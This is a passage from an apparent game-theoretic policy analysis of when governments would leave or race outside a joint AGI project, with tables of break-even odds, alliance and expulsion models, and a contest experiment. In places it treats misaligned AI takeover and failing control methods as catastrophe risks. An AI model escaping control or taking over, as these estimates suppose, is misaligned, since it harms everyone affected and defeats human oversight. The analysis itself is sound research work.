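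A member deciding whether to leave must estimate how likely a lead is to be decisive, even if this dispute remains unsettled. Suppose that a decisive lead gives the winner 100 and the losers 10, while a lead that fades gives them 60 and 50. If the member thinks the two are equally likely, the average payoffs are 80 and 30, the same as in the copying example, and the break-even odds are 0.65. If it sees only a 25 percent chance of a decisive lead, the break-even odds rise to about 0.75. If it puts that chance below about 6 percent, it would stay even if it were certain to win.

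A strong member with a 72 percent chance of winning has a lower threshold, and leaves if it puts the chance of a decisive lead above about 29 percent. Leaders would have to guess that chance before anyone had built AGI, and they would act on their guess even if it was wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that the fear that a rival is about to gain the power to disarm others could provoke a preventive attack, even if no such power is possible.

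## Whether catastrophe risk makes winning alone a losing bet

A state that wins the race to AGI could still lose control of it. In the running example, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent in a race and 5 percent in the joint project. Researchers disagree about how much this risk should deter a state from racing. In several models, states hold back out of self-interest if a catastrophe would be bad enough. In another, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether a state rushes to deploy AGI first, even if everyone would die.

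The disagreement is mostly about whether a government expects others to race if it holds back. A government that holds back avoids the whole danger of a race if nobody else would race, but if others would race regardless, most of the danger remains and the government mainly gives up its chance of winning.

### How much danger would deter a certain winner

In the running example, the break-even odds rise quickly with the danger of racing, provided the chance of catastrophe in the joint project stays at 5 percent:

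| Chance of catastrophe in a race (r) | Break-even odds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.48 |
| 15% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.97 |

If r is the probability of catastrophe, a member that is certain to win gets 95 − 200r by leaving, because in a catastrophe it loses the prize of 100 and a further 100. Once r passes 31 percent, this is less than the 33 it gets by staying, so leaving is worse whatever its chance of winning.

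Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a high risk from loss of control, though they take no position on how likely it is. Such a system would be a deadly threat to its makers if they lost control of it. It would also have to outclass every other frontier AI system of its day, so AI capabilities would probably have to jump very quickly. Methods that controlled weaker systems might then fail, and developers would have little time to find new ones. A race would make this worse by drawing resources away from research on control.

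If they are right, a larger gap between the payoffs for winning and losing comes with more danger. With W at 110, L at 0 and a 15 percent danger from racing, the break-even odds are 0.57. If the jump in capabilities that widened the gap also raised the danger to 25 percent, the break-even odds would rise to 0.76.

However, a sudden jump in capabilities would also endanger the joint project. If the project's own chance of catastrophe rose by the same ten points, from 5 to 15 percent, the break-even odds would be only 0.59. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore deters a member from leaving only to the extent that the jump would be more dangerous in a race than in the project. They give reasons to expect this, chiefly haste and neglect of control research, but don't estimate the difference.

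### When two states would both rather hold back

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state prefers pausing to racing. In their model, a state that pauses keeps developing AI and can still win, but it takes every precaution and moves more slowly. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both states.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be greater than 1, unlike in the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

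Two equally capable states each have an even chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, its odds improve by a factor of e^(0.15/σ), where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, so the racer wins 82 percent of the time. The expected payoffs to one state are:

| The state's choice | The rival pauses | The rival races |
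|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1824 − 0.1226C |
| Race | 0.6949 − 0.1226C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when 0.5 ≥ 0.6949 − 0.1226C, which requires C to be at least about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is at least as good when 0.1824 − 0.1226C ≥ 0.425 − 0.15C, which requires C to be at least about 8.9.

The second threshold is much higher because pausing does little to prevent catastrophe when the rival is racing. If the rival has paused, a state that also pauses removes a 12.3 percent chance of catastrophe. If the rival is racing, pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 percent and cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent.

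Roussel and colleagues name the resulting strategic worlds "preemption" (below 1.6), "trust" (between 1.6 and 8.9) and "safe harmony" (above 8.9). In a fourth, "subversion", the states are unequal, and the weaker one races while the leader pauses.

Both thresholds fall if winning is worth less or if a head start is less reliable. If the loser keeps 30 percent of what a safe winner gets, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner takes everything but σ doubles to 0.2, a state that races alone has only a 68 percent chance of winning, and they are about 0.8 and 2.2.

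In the running example, a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, so C is 1. Two equal states with those payoffs would race in this model. But the same payoffs can keep members in a joint project, because a member that leaves gets no head start over its partners.

The model's 15 percent is a fixed penalty for racing that depends only on the winner's choice. Roussel and colleagues note that a loser might keep building its own system after the race, which would add to the danger. They also treat C as known and equal for both states, although each government would act on its own estimate.

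### Why a shared catastrophe can drop out of the decision

David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan's race is already under way, and each of two players must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Let V be the value of the AGI, I the cost of the investment and q the chance that the system is aligned. S is the follower's share of the prize. (S and q have these meanings only in this formula.)

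The first to deploy expects:

(1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

The follower expects:

SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is in both payoffs because a misaligned AGI harms the follower as much as the leader. When the two are set equal, it cancels, leaving:

V = I / [(1 − 2S)q]

A player deploys as soon as the AGI is worth more than this threshold. D isn't in the formula, so the threshold is the same whether a catastrophe would be damaging or fatal to everyone.

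Suppose the investment costs 5, the chance of alignment is 85 percent, the follower gets a tenth of the prize and a catastrophe costs 100. Each player deploys once the AGI is worth about 7.4, even though its expected payoff is then −14.4. Waiting would be no better, because its expected payoff would also be −14.4 if its rival deployed first. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the AGI is worth more than about 26. Tan calls the range between 7.4 and 26 the "suicide region". If a catastrophe cost 1,000 instead of 100, the top of the range would rise to about 203 and the bottom would stay at 7.4.

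Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that does not strike first keeps the peace, at least for the moment, so the harm from a nuclear war is a reason only against attacking, and the more destructive the war would be, the less attractive an attack becomes. In the AGI race, a player that does not deploy is still exposed to its rival's system.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that both players wait. In the model, safety research makes AGI more likely to be aligned as time passes, so both would benefit from a delay. The threshold comes from comparing deploying now with having the rival deploy now, at the same level of safety. We can therefore use it to tell who would want to go first if someone is about to deploy, but not whether either would deploy if it could count on the other to wait. Tan recognizes this difference, and says that Abraham and colleagues describe the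 situation before a race starts, while his own model takes the rival's acceleration as given.

Tan concludes that "warning shots", limited AI disasters that might frighten governments into cooperating, would help only if they led governments to change the payoffs themselves. After a warning shot, both players might believe that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but this would raise D in both payoffs and leave the threshold unchanged.

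They could do that by making whoever deploys an uncertified system pay a penalty that its rival doesn't. For each player to be as cautious as would be best for both, the penalty would have to be twice D, which Tan concedes no company or state could afford. They could also guarantee the follower a larger share of the prize, about 43 percent in the example. A joint project between two equal partners offers each of them half, so it would already meet this condition if it held together.

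#### Racing because the rival is less careful

The cancellation breaks down if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival, and racing then becomes more attractive. If the follower gets nothing from a safe system, deploying first is worth an extra D times the difference between the two systems' chances of being aligned, so a player that expects a worse catastrophe has more reason to go first. Suppose a government thinks its own system has an 85 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's has 75 percent. With D at 100, going first is worth an extra 10, twice the cost of the investment. The government would deploy even an AGI with no economic value to keep its rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

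Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified their company's work partly by the need to keep less responsible developers from leading. All three might be sincere, but at most one can be running the safest company.

A government could leave a joint project for the same reason, though it would have less cause to, because as a member it can vote for more caution without starting a race. The motive is likely to be strongest in a government whose partners keep outvoting it on safety.

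### The risk that leaving adds

The exit condition can produce either result. It has so far compared a race that has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe with a project that has a 5 percent chance. Suppose instead that an outsider is already racing and will continue whatever the member does, so the chance of catastrophe is r either way. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that the project would still give the member its share of 40 if there were no catastrophe. The member leaves if:

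(1 − r)[pW + (1 − p)L] − rD − c > (1 − r)S − rD

The term rD is on both sides and cancels, as in Tan's model. The break-even odds are:

p* = [S + c/(1 − r) − L] / (W − L)

When r is 0.15, the break-even odds are 0.40. Doubling r to 0.30 raises them only to 0.41, and this small increase comes from the cost of the solo program, which the member pays even if it never enjoys the prize, not from the harm of a catastrophe. By contrast, if the project would otherwise hold and keep its own risk at 5 percent, doubling r raises the break-even odds from 0.58 to 0.97.

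The next table gives the break-even odds for several combinations of risk, with the loss from a catastrophe at its usual 100 and at 1,000:

| Chance of catastrophe if the member stays | If it leaves | Break-even odds, D = 100 | Break-even odds, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.58 | None |
| 5% | 30% | 0.97 | None |
| 20% | 30% | 0.63 | None |
| 15% | 15% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.41 | 0.41 |

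"None" means that the member would stay even if it were certain to win. The loss from a catastrophe, D, affects the decision only in proportion to the risk that leaving adds, r − j. D therefore has no effect, however large it is, if leaving adds no risk. A loss of 1,000 is more than enough to keep every member in if leaving adds ten percentage points. With D at 1,000 and the project's risk at 5 percent, an added risk of just under five points would deter even a member that was sure to win.

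The game that Abraham and colleagues built at RAND, an American research organization, contains both cases. In the earlier example from that game, the winner's advantage is 90, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 0.65. If at least one country accelerates, the added risk lowers both countries' expected payoffs. Suppose it lowers each by 20. If its rival keeps to the slower pace, a country that accelerates gains 13.5 in expected prize but loses 20 to the added risk, so it does better by holding back. If its rival has already accelerated, the country loses the 20 whatever it does, and it gains 13.5 by accelerating too. Raising the loss from 20 to 200 would therefore make a country much less willing to start a race but would not deter it from joining one.

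The cancellation is complete in this game because Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates all the danger, though they acknowledge that two might create more. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the cancellation is partial because a state that pauses while its rival races still removes 2.7 points of risk. A state can therefore prefer to pause if the potential catastrophe is large enough.

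Danger therefore deters the first exit from a joint project more than later ones. While all the capable states are members, whoever leaves is responsible for starting the race. Once one has left and begun racing, the others can tell themselves that the harm is done. Danger also does less to hold together a project that leaves out a capable rival. If a project without China believed that China would race regardless, each of its members would treat much of the risk as unavoidable and mainly compare the prizes.

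A government with something to gain from leaving has a reason to believe that a race is inevitable, because it would then not be responsible for the danger. To justify that belief, it would need good evidence that a rival was already racing and would continue even if the project stayed together.

### When a leader's restraint lowers the danger

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* explains why restraint might help even against a determined racer. In their model, two firms develop a technology while safety research advances at a steady pace. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's technology exceeds what safety research can handle. A leader that slows down therefore reduces the danger immediately, and its rival can't raise the danger again until it catches up.

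Fudenberg and Koh work out when each firm would rather pace itself. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow as its own technology advances, β the rate at which they shrink as its rival's advances, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development. Take the simplest version, in which the risk of disaster is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety:

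- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get if they race together instead of keeping pace with safety research. If the risk is below this, even joint restraint isn't worthwhile. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the risk is above this, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even though its rival gains ground. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up, raising g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2 because firms give up much less growth by keeping pace with it.

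The players are firms that care only about profits, so a disaster costs them only lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They add that firms that took wider harm into account would find pacing easier to sustain, which should also be true of governments that care about their citizens' survival.

Their model suggests that a strong member's exit adds more danger than a weak one's, because a member that would lead the race pushes the frontier forward and one that stays well behind doesn't. The members with the best odds of winning have the most to gain from leaving, but they would then also be the least justified in assuming that their exit doesn't affect the danger.

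### Why companies might race toward a likely catastrophe

The three companies in Gan's model race through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months instead of 69, despite a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. To explain why, Gan asks how much safer another month of delay would have to make the world before a company would accept it.

He measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk over the whole period. Under a common rule, the companies would accept an extra month if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A company racing against two others wants a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Three things make up this figure:

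| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Getting the profits sooner | 0.0025 |
| Ignoring the danger to the two rivals | 0.005 |
| Improving the odds of winning the prize | 0.075 |

If speed didn't help a company win the prize, the dangerous stretch would last 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If each company took full account of the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33 percent. Neither competing for the prize nor ignoring the danger produces the 75 percent chance alone. When a company ignores most of the danger it creates, that danger counts for less against everything the company gains from speed, including better odds of winning.

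This breakdown explains the race that Gan assumes, but it isn't evidence that real companies would accept such a risk, because he set the pull of the prize at whatever strength would make them race at the assumed pace. If a catastrophe happens in his model, a company loses only what it stood to gain. A government would presumably also count its citizens' lives, so it would have more to lose.

The danger also depends on the number of racers. In Gan's model, two racing companies face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, and a third raises it to 75 percent because each company then races harder. With those figures in the running example, a member certain to win would expect −55 if it left and −34 if it stayed. That would be a strong reason not to join a race already under way, though Gan's third company brings its own computing power, whereas a departing member might take some of the project's.

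Safety measures that leave the race in place work less well than they first appear to. If every company had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the companies would respond by raising the share they use to advance AI from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 percent, but it would fall further without that response. In the running example, if safety research lowered the danger of a race from 15 to 10 percent without making the joint project safer, the break-even odds would fall from 0.58 to 0.48, and more members would be tempted to leave. A joint project that publishes its safety research might therefore make the world safer but also make its own members more likely to leave.

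Sharing research on AI capabilities has a better effect in Gan's model. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would move the whole industry closer to danger. The companies would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Members of a joint project who share everything would be in this position until they left.

### How far estimates of the risk differ

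To apply the exit condition, a government has to estimate the risk of catastrophe. A government that puts the joint project's risk at 5 percent and has even odds of winning a race would leave if it thought the race had less than an 11 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. That threshold rises to about 21 percent if its chance of winning is 72 percent, and to 31 percent if it is certain to win.

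Expert estimates fall on both sides of these thresholds. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. In 2022, Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios, estimated a 75 percent chance that development at full speed would end in catastrophe, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the same figure for a rapid takeoff with almost no effort on safety.

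The estimates differ partly because they cover different scenarios. The researchers were estimating the risk from AI in general, including futures in which development is slow or careful. The 75 percent estimates assume a fast or careless race, so they should be higher. But a member most needs to know the difference in danger between a race and the joint project it would be leaving, and none of these estimates measures that.

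Experts also disagree widely on the same question. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, while the rest thought it less likely. Their own figure of 15 percent is better understood as a reasonable choice within a wide range than as the evidence-based estimate they call it, because the surveys they cite don't support that number in particular.

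Governments' beliefs are harder to determine, but Roussel and colleagues infer rising concern from what governments did in 2023 and 2024. The Biden administration ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that warned of catastrophic risks, and the United Kingdom and the United States set up AI safety institutes. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such institutes.

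These steps show that governments took the danger seriously enough to study it, but not that any government thought it large enough to give up a lead. Policy can also change quickly. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and Abraham and colleagues cite his administration's AI action plan from that July as an example of the emphasis on national leadership. Public concern has lasted longer, at least in the United States, where 64 percent of respondents to a 2025 poll said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

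A government's decision to race also doesn't show that it thinks the risk is low. Tan observes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as many experts were warning of disaster. Both governments may have dismissed the warnings, but if each expected the other to race anyway, the cancellation argument implies that both would have sped up whether they put the risk at 5 percent or 50 percent.

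Most of these models give every state the same estimate of the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of their own model. In a joint project, members' estimates can affect who leaves. Suppose a member has a 72 percent chance of winning alone. If it thinks a race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, leaving is worth 52 to it and staying is worth 33, so it leaves. If it thinks the chance is 30 percent, leaving is worth only 17, so it stays. Partners who believe the higher figure might assume that the member does too and see no need to give it any other reason to stay.

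## How the remaining members respond to an exit

The exit condition has so far treated a leaver's former partners as a single rival. But they might stay allied and still hold back on spending, each hoping that the others will pay. Or they might break up and race one another as well as the leaver. A member has to guess which would happen before it can tell whether it would gain by leaving.

### A three-member example

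Suppose three identical members share a project worth 1, so each gets 1/3. If one leaves, it competes against the remaining pair for the whole prize under the ratio form with m = 1. Each unit of spending costs 1, the losing side gets nothing, and there is no risk of catastrophe.

Let x be the leaver's spending and y the combined spending of the other two. First suppose that those two stay allied and would split the prize equally, but that each decides separately how much to spend. An extra unit from the leaver raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², and it would win the whole prize. An extra unit from one ally raises the alliance's chance by x/(x + y)², but that ally would get only half the prize. Everyone spends until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

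- Leaver: y/(x + y)² = 1
- Each ally: ½ × x/(x + y)² = 1

At the solution, the leaver spends x = 2/9 and its two former partners together spend y = 1/9. The leaver therefore wins two-thirds of the time, and its expected payoff is 2/3 − 2/9 = 4/9. Each former partner spends 1/18 for a one-third chance of winning half the prize, so its expected payoff is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9.

If the alliance collapses instead, all three race separately. Each spends 2/9 and has a 1/3 chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 1/9 after spending. The two remaining members could also act as one by adopting a binding rule that sets their contributions. Each side then spends 1/4 and has an equal chance of winning, so the leaver's expected payoff is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

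| What happens | The member that might leave | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The others stay allied but spend separately | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| The others break up | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The others act as one | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A member gains by leaving only if the others stay allied without coordinating their spending. If the only other possibility were that the alliance collapsed, a member would do better by leaving only if it thought the alliance was more than two-thirds likely to survive.

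### Would the others stay together?

*Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) compares two rules that Hart and Kurz proposed in 1983 for what happens when a member leaves a group. Under the first, the remaining members stay together, as the internal stability test also assumes, and the only stable outcome is for everyone to compete alone. Under the second, the group dissolves, and a single group containing everyone can be stable if its members don't lose too much of the prize by sharing it.

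The difference grows with the number of members. Forethought's project would have nine founders. If all nine were equal, a founder that left would get 0.79 if the other eight stayed allied and spent separately, but only 0.01 if they broke up, compared with 0.11 for staying.

The threat of a collapse deters a member from leaving only if the others would actually break up. In the three-member example they are indifferent, since each gets 1/9 either way. Sánchez-Pagés shows that they would prefer to break up if sharing a prize used up some of its value, for example through quarrels over how to divide it.

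In one of his examples, five players share a prize of 100, but sharing is so wasteful that each gets only 9. If one leaves and the other four stay together, the leaver gets 79 and the others get 1.1 each. Each of the four would do better alone, so they split up and all five players get 4. A member that foresees this stays. If sharing wasted nothing, the four could stay allied, and the first member to choose would leave. Some waste from sharing can therefore hold a project together, although too much leaves everyone racing alone.

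Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2002), in *When does universal peace prevail?*, study secession when each extra unit of spending costs more than the last. They also find that a member gains by leaving if the others stay allied and spend separately, but not if the others break up. With three members and a cost of half the square of spending, a leaver gets 0.375 if the other two stay allied and 0.222 if they break up. The other two would narrowly prefer to break up, which gives them 0.222 each instead of 0.219. When players form groups one after another, each foreseeing how the rest will respond, everyone ends up in a single group.

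A difference of 0.003 is a weak basis for predicting what governments would do. The remaining members could also do better than either by setting their spending jointly, which would give each of them 0.232 and the leaver 0.293. The leaver would still get less than the 0.333 it would have received by staying.

However, joint spending protects only small projects in these models. When spending costs 1 per unit, a leaver that faces a united group gets a payoff of 1/4 regardless of the group's size, which is more than an equal share in a project with five or more members. The threshold is the same under the rising costs that Bloch and colleagues use. They conclude that a lone member can still gain by leaving a group that sets its spending jointly.

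The remaining members must also keep to their rule. In the three-member example, if the remaining two would otherwise stay allied but spend separately, the third is deterred from leaving only if it thinks they are at least 57 percent likely to act as one. Bloch reports an early study in which only 27 percent of military allies honored their commitments, and later work that took account of the exact treaty terms and put the rate nearer 75 percent. In the example, leaving would be worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Neither rate is a good estimate for an AGI project, though, because honoring a promise to fight is quite different from honoring a promise to fund a laboratory.

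### The alliance formation puzzle

Contest models also make it hard to explain why rivals form alliances. Suppose the three members in the example are already racing separately, and two of them consider an alliance against the third. Each of the two would get 1/9 with or without the alliance, while the third's payoff would rise from 1/9 to 4/9 because its rivals would spend less. Real states nevertheless often ally against a common rival, and economists call this mismatch the alliance formation puzzle.

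Free-riding is one cause. Another is the fear that the winners will then fight one another over what they have won. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, model three players, two of whom can ally against the third and, if they win, fight each other. Whatever the balance of strength, no two players both prefer an alliance to a three-way fight. With equal players and rising costs, each ally expects a payoff of 0.151, compared with 0.222 in the three-way fight, while the outsider's payoff rises from 0.222 to 0.41.

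Most of that loss comes from the second contest, between the allies. If they could split the prize peacefully, each would expect 0.219, almost as much as in the open fight. Esteban and Sákovics also consider two players with similar aims, who each benefit partly if the other wins. This reduces the loss, but the two still lose by allying unless their aims are identical.

In an AGI project, the second contest would be over who controls the system if the remaining members build it before the leaver. Because of this contest, each remaining member in the three-member example would value winning the race at 1/4 instead of 1/2 and would spend less on the race. The leaver would win 80 percent of the time and have a payoff of 0.64, while each remaining member would get 0.03. The remaining members would be better off breaking up at once.

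Fear of a fight over the finished AGI could also undermine a project that nobody has left yet. If all three members expected such a fight, staying would be worth only 1/9 to each, the same as racing from the start. Clear terms for sharing control therefore make staying more valuable and give the remaining members more reason to compete for the prize if someone leaves.

#### When alliances do pay

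Skaperdas showed in 1998 that two of three players will ally if their combined resources count for more than the sum of their separate ones. Under the ratio form, this happens when m is above 1. Suppose three players have one unit of resources each and m is 2. If all three compete separately, each wins a third of the time. If two pool their resources, they have an impact of 2² = 4 against the third player's 1, so they win 80 percent of the time. If they then settle the prize by an even contest, each ally wins it 40 percent of the time.

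But Skaperdas held each player's effort fixed. Esteban and Sákovics point out that allies who choose their own effort may free-ride enough to cancel the benefit of pooling.

*The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) shows that budget limits of intermediate size can make alliances worthwhile despite free-riding and the danger of internal conflict. Spending limits can also discourage exit. In the three-member example, the leaver profits by spending 0.22, far more than its former partners do. If no member could spend more than about 0.09, leaving would be worth less than 1/3 even if the other two spent separately.

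In some models, alliances form without either of these conditions. Garfinkel (2004) finds that alliances tend to reduce the overall severity of conflict, and that this alone is generally enough for them to form, even though the winners must later compete over the proceeds. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, find that distrust between allies makes them commit more resources and free-ride less, which improves their chance of winning. Mistrust among the remaining members could therefore either help a leaver or make its rivals more dangerous.

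### Shutting the leaver out of shared technology

*Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (Dollinger, 2024) gives the remaining members a way to make the leaver's own program more expensive, which the models above do not. Players can form alliances, whose members pool their efforts and share the prize, and technological partnerships, which lower each member's cost of effort. The more members a partnership has, the lower that cost is. If a player leaves the alliance and this harms its technological partners, they can expel it from the partnership too.

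Suppose all three members belong to both the alliance and the technology-sharing partnership, and each player's cost is (effort / partnership size)². A member that leaves the alliance but keeps the technology wins half the time and has a payoff of 0.375, which is more than it would get by staying. If the others expel it from the partnership, it wins only a third of the time and its payoff is 0.222.

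In this version of the model, the threat of expulsion deters members from leaving, whatever the project's size. An expelled leaver's chance of winning is exactly 1/n, where n is the original number of members. Its expected prize is therefore no larger than the share it gave up, and its effort further reduces its payoff.

The remaining members have good reason to carry out their threat to expel the leaver. In the three-member case, doing so raises each of their payoffs from 0.219 to 0.306. Dollinger proves that the threat is credible for any number of members when everyone starts in both groups.

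Expulsion works less well when each extra unit of effort costs the same, because allies then free-ride more. Dollinger finds that expulsion can't hold together an alliance of everyone under these costs. By his formulas, an expelled leaver gets a quarter of the prize's value however many members remain, which is more than an equal share in a project of five or more.

A joint AGI project could shut out a leaver in a similar way by denying it chips and new models. But it couldn't make the leaver's researchers forget what they had learned, so a real leaver would keep some of the benefits of the partnership. Losing access would hurt most if the leaver still depended on its former partners for chips and models.

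### An experiment with three players

*Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2013) tested how people behave in such a contest. The 231 participants, mainly students, competed in groups of three for a prize of 450 tokens, worth €10. Players A and B could form an alliance against player C, or all three could compete separately. Each player chose how many tokens to spend and lost them whether or not they won. The chance of winning followed the ratio form with m = 1.

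Everyone played 15 rounds in which a computer decided whether A and B were allied and 15 in which A and B voted. If they disagreed, the computer chose at random. The players got new opponents every round, so they couldn't build trust or punish anyone later. Theory predicts that A and B do equally well either way, so the experimenters charged each of them 5 tokens for one of the two options to make them think about the choice.

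In the last ten rounds of voting, 62.6 percent of votes were for an alliance when there was a fee for competing separately, and 49.3 percent were when the fee was for forming an alliance. Players who had spent more than average in the three-way contests were significantly less likely to want an alliance. Herbst and colleagues call them "strong players" and explain that they are less willing because an ally who spends little can free-ride on them.

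The allies spent far more than theory predicts:

| Contest | Predicted spending per player | When the computer chose | When A and B voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B allied | 25 | 51.9 | 62.9 |
| All three separate (average for A and B) | 100 | 136.0 | 155.6 |

Among allies, average spending was highest, at 87.4 tokens, for players who had voted against an alliance but ended up in one because their partner wanted it. They probably expected their partner to spend little and spent more to compensate.

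Voluntary alliances won 48.2 percent of their contests and imposed ones 47.3 percent. In theory, allies who spend separately should win only a third of the time, and two players acting as one should win half. A state that leaves a joint project expecting its former partners to free-ride might therefore be wrong. Voluntary allies spent more than imposed ones even though the strongest players tended to avoid alliances, so choosing the alliance seemed to increase commitment. Their chance of winning barely rose, because player C also spent more against them.

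The experiment only indirectly supports the idea that the members best able to go alone are the hardest to keep. The strong players had the same resources as everyone else and differed only in how much they were willing to spend. No one left an existing alliance, so the results can't show how partners react to a departure. Governments may respond more angrily or more slowly than students who have just met.

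### How well the models fit an AGI project

Most of these models treat the remaining members as armies or lobbyists that each decide what to contribute. A joint AGI project would probably be more unified. Members of Forethought's proposed project would invest in proportion to their equity, which works like a binding rule and makes free-riding harder. If the remaining governments kept paying after an exit, the leaver would face something close to the united group in the three-member example. But parliaments might refuse to replace the leaver's contribution, and each government might wait for the others to do so.

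The models also let players spend as much as they like, while AI developers face shortages of chips and power. Such limits can reverse the effect of a collapse on the leaver. In the three-member example, a collapse hurts the leaver because its former partners spend more when each is competing for the whole prize. If everyone's resources are fixed, the partners can't spend more, and the collapse helps the leaver by dividing their resources.

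Suppose the member in the running example has 55 percent of the inputs and two equal partners hold the rest. When m is 2, a member that leaves wins 60 percent of the time if its partners stay together and 75 percent if they split up. A split therefore raises the value of leaving from 34.3 to 45.8, while staying is still worth 33. When m is 1, a split doesn't change the departing member's odds. The partners have more reason to stay together in a decisive race, because when m is 2 they would win 40 percent of the time together but only about 13 percent each if they split up.

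A breakup could still deter this member by making the race more dangerous. The figure of 45.8 holds the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent, but Gan's model suggests that a third racer would raise it. If the breakup pushed the chance above about 22 percent, the member would do better by staying. The threat of a breakup therefore mainly deters members that fear higher spending or catastrophe, and a strong member that feared neither would welcome it.

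The order in which members commit also matters. *Alliances and strategic advantage in sequential-move contests* (Chang and Sellak, 2025) finds that a lone player who moves first has an advantage over two opponents who arm separately, but that the two can gain the advantage by arming jointly. The benefit of moving first can be small, however. In the three-member example, a leaver that committed its spending before the other two in a three-way race would get 0.125 instead of 0.111, still far less than the 0.33 it gave up. The value of a real head start depends on how much time the others have to respond.

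Most of the models assume that the members divide a fixed prize. Sánchez-Pagés notes that if members would get the same benefit whether they won the prize or shared it peacefully, they would have no reason to fight. The more of AGI's value the members can all enjoy at once, the less any of them gains by leaving, however the others would respond.

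## When a lagging member gambles on a risky solo program

A member with a 20 percent chance of winning alone has little reason to leave a joint project. In the running example, leaving is worth 3.8 to it and staying is worth 33. But the 20 percent figure assumes a careful solo program. The member could improve its odds by cutting corners on safety, for example by skipping tests or giving more of its research to AI systems it can't reliably control. Whether a government would take that gamble depends largely on how bad it thinks losing would be.

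### Gambling for resurrection

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explain why a leader might prefer a gamble that is bad for the country. Citizens usually know less than their leader about whether a war is a good idea, so they judge the leader by how it turns out. The threat of dismissal after a defeat discourages reckless wars, but it can also prolong a war that is going badly. A leader who ends such a war will lose office, and further losses would badly hurt the country but hardly affect the leader. The leader may therefore keep fighting for a small chance of victory, even though well-informed citizens would want to stop. Economists also use "gambling for resurrection" to describe the failing American savings banks of the 1980s that took bigger risks as their net worth fell, since deposit insurance covered much of the possible loss.

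Downs and Rocke describe only a leader who continues a losing war. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) also covers a leader who starts a war, and in its model the leader doesn't need to know anything that citizens don't. The leader stays in office if more than half of a group of supporters remain loyal, and each supporter is more likely to remain loyal if the conflict turns out well. Suppose there are 200 supporters and the outcome is scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). By the model's formula, a leader who is sure to get 0.4 has about an 8 percent chance of staying in office. A gamble with equal chances of 0.55 and 0.25 has the same average outcome but raises that chance to 38 percent.

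By contrast, a leader who is sure to get 0.6 should not gamble, because a gamble between 0.75 and 0.45 would cut the chance of staying in office from 92 percent to 62 percent. The same person can therefore be cautious when things are going well and reckless when they are going badly, without any change in temperament.

A country that comes second in a race to AGI might still be fairly prosperous, but its leader might lose power. The leader could therefore put a much lower value on L, the payoff from losing, than the citizens do.

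### Why laggards take risks

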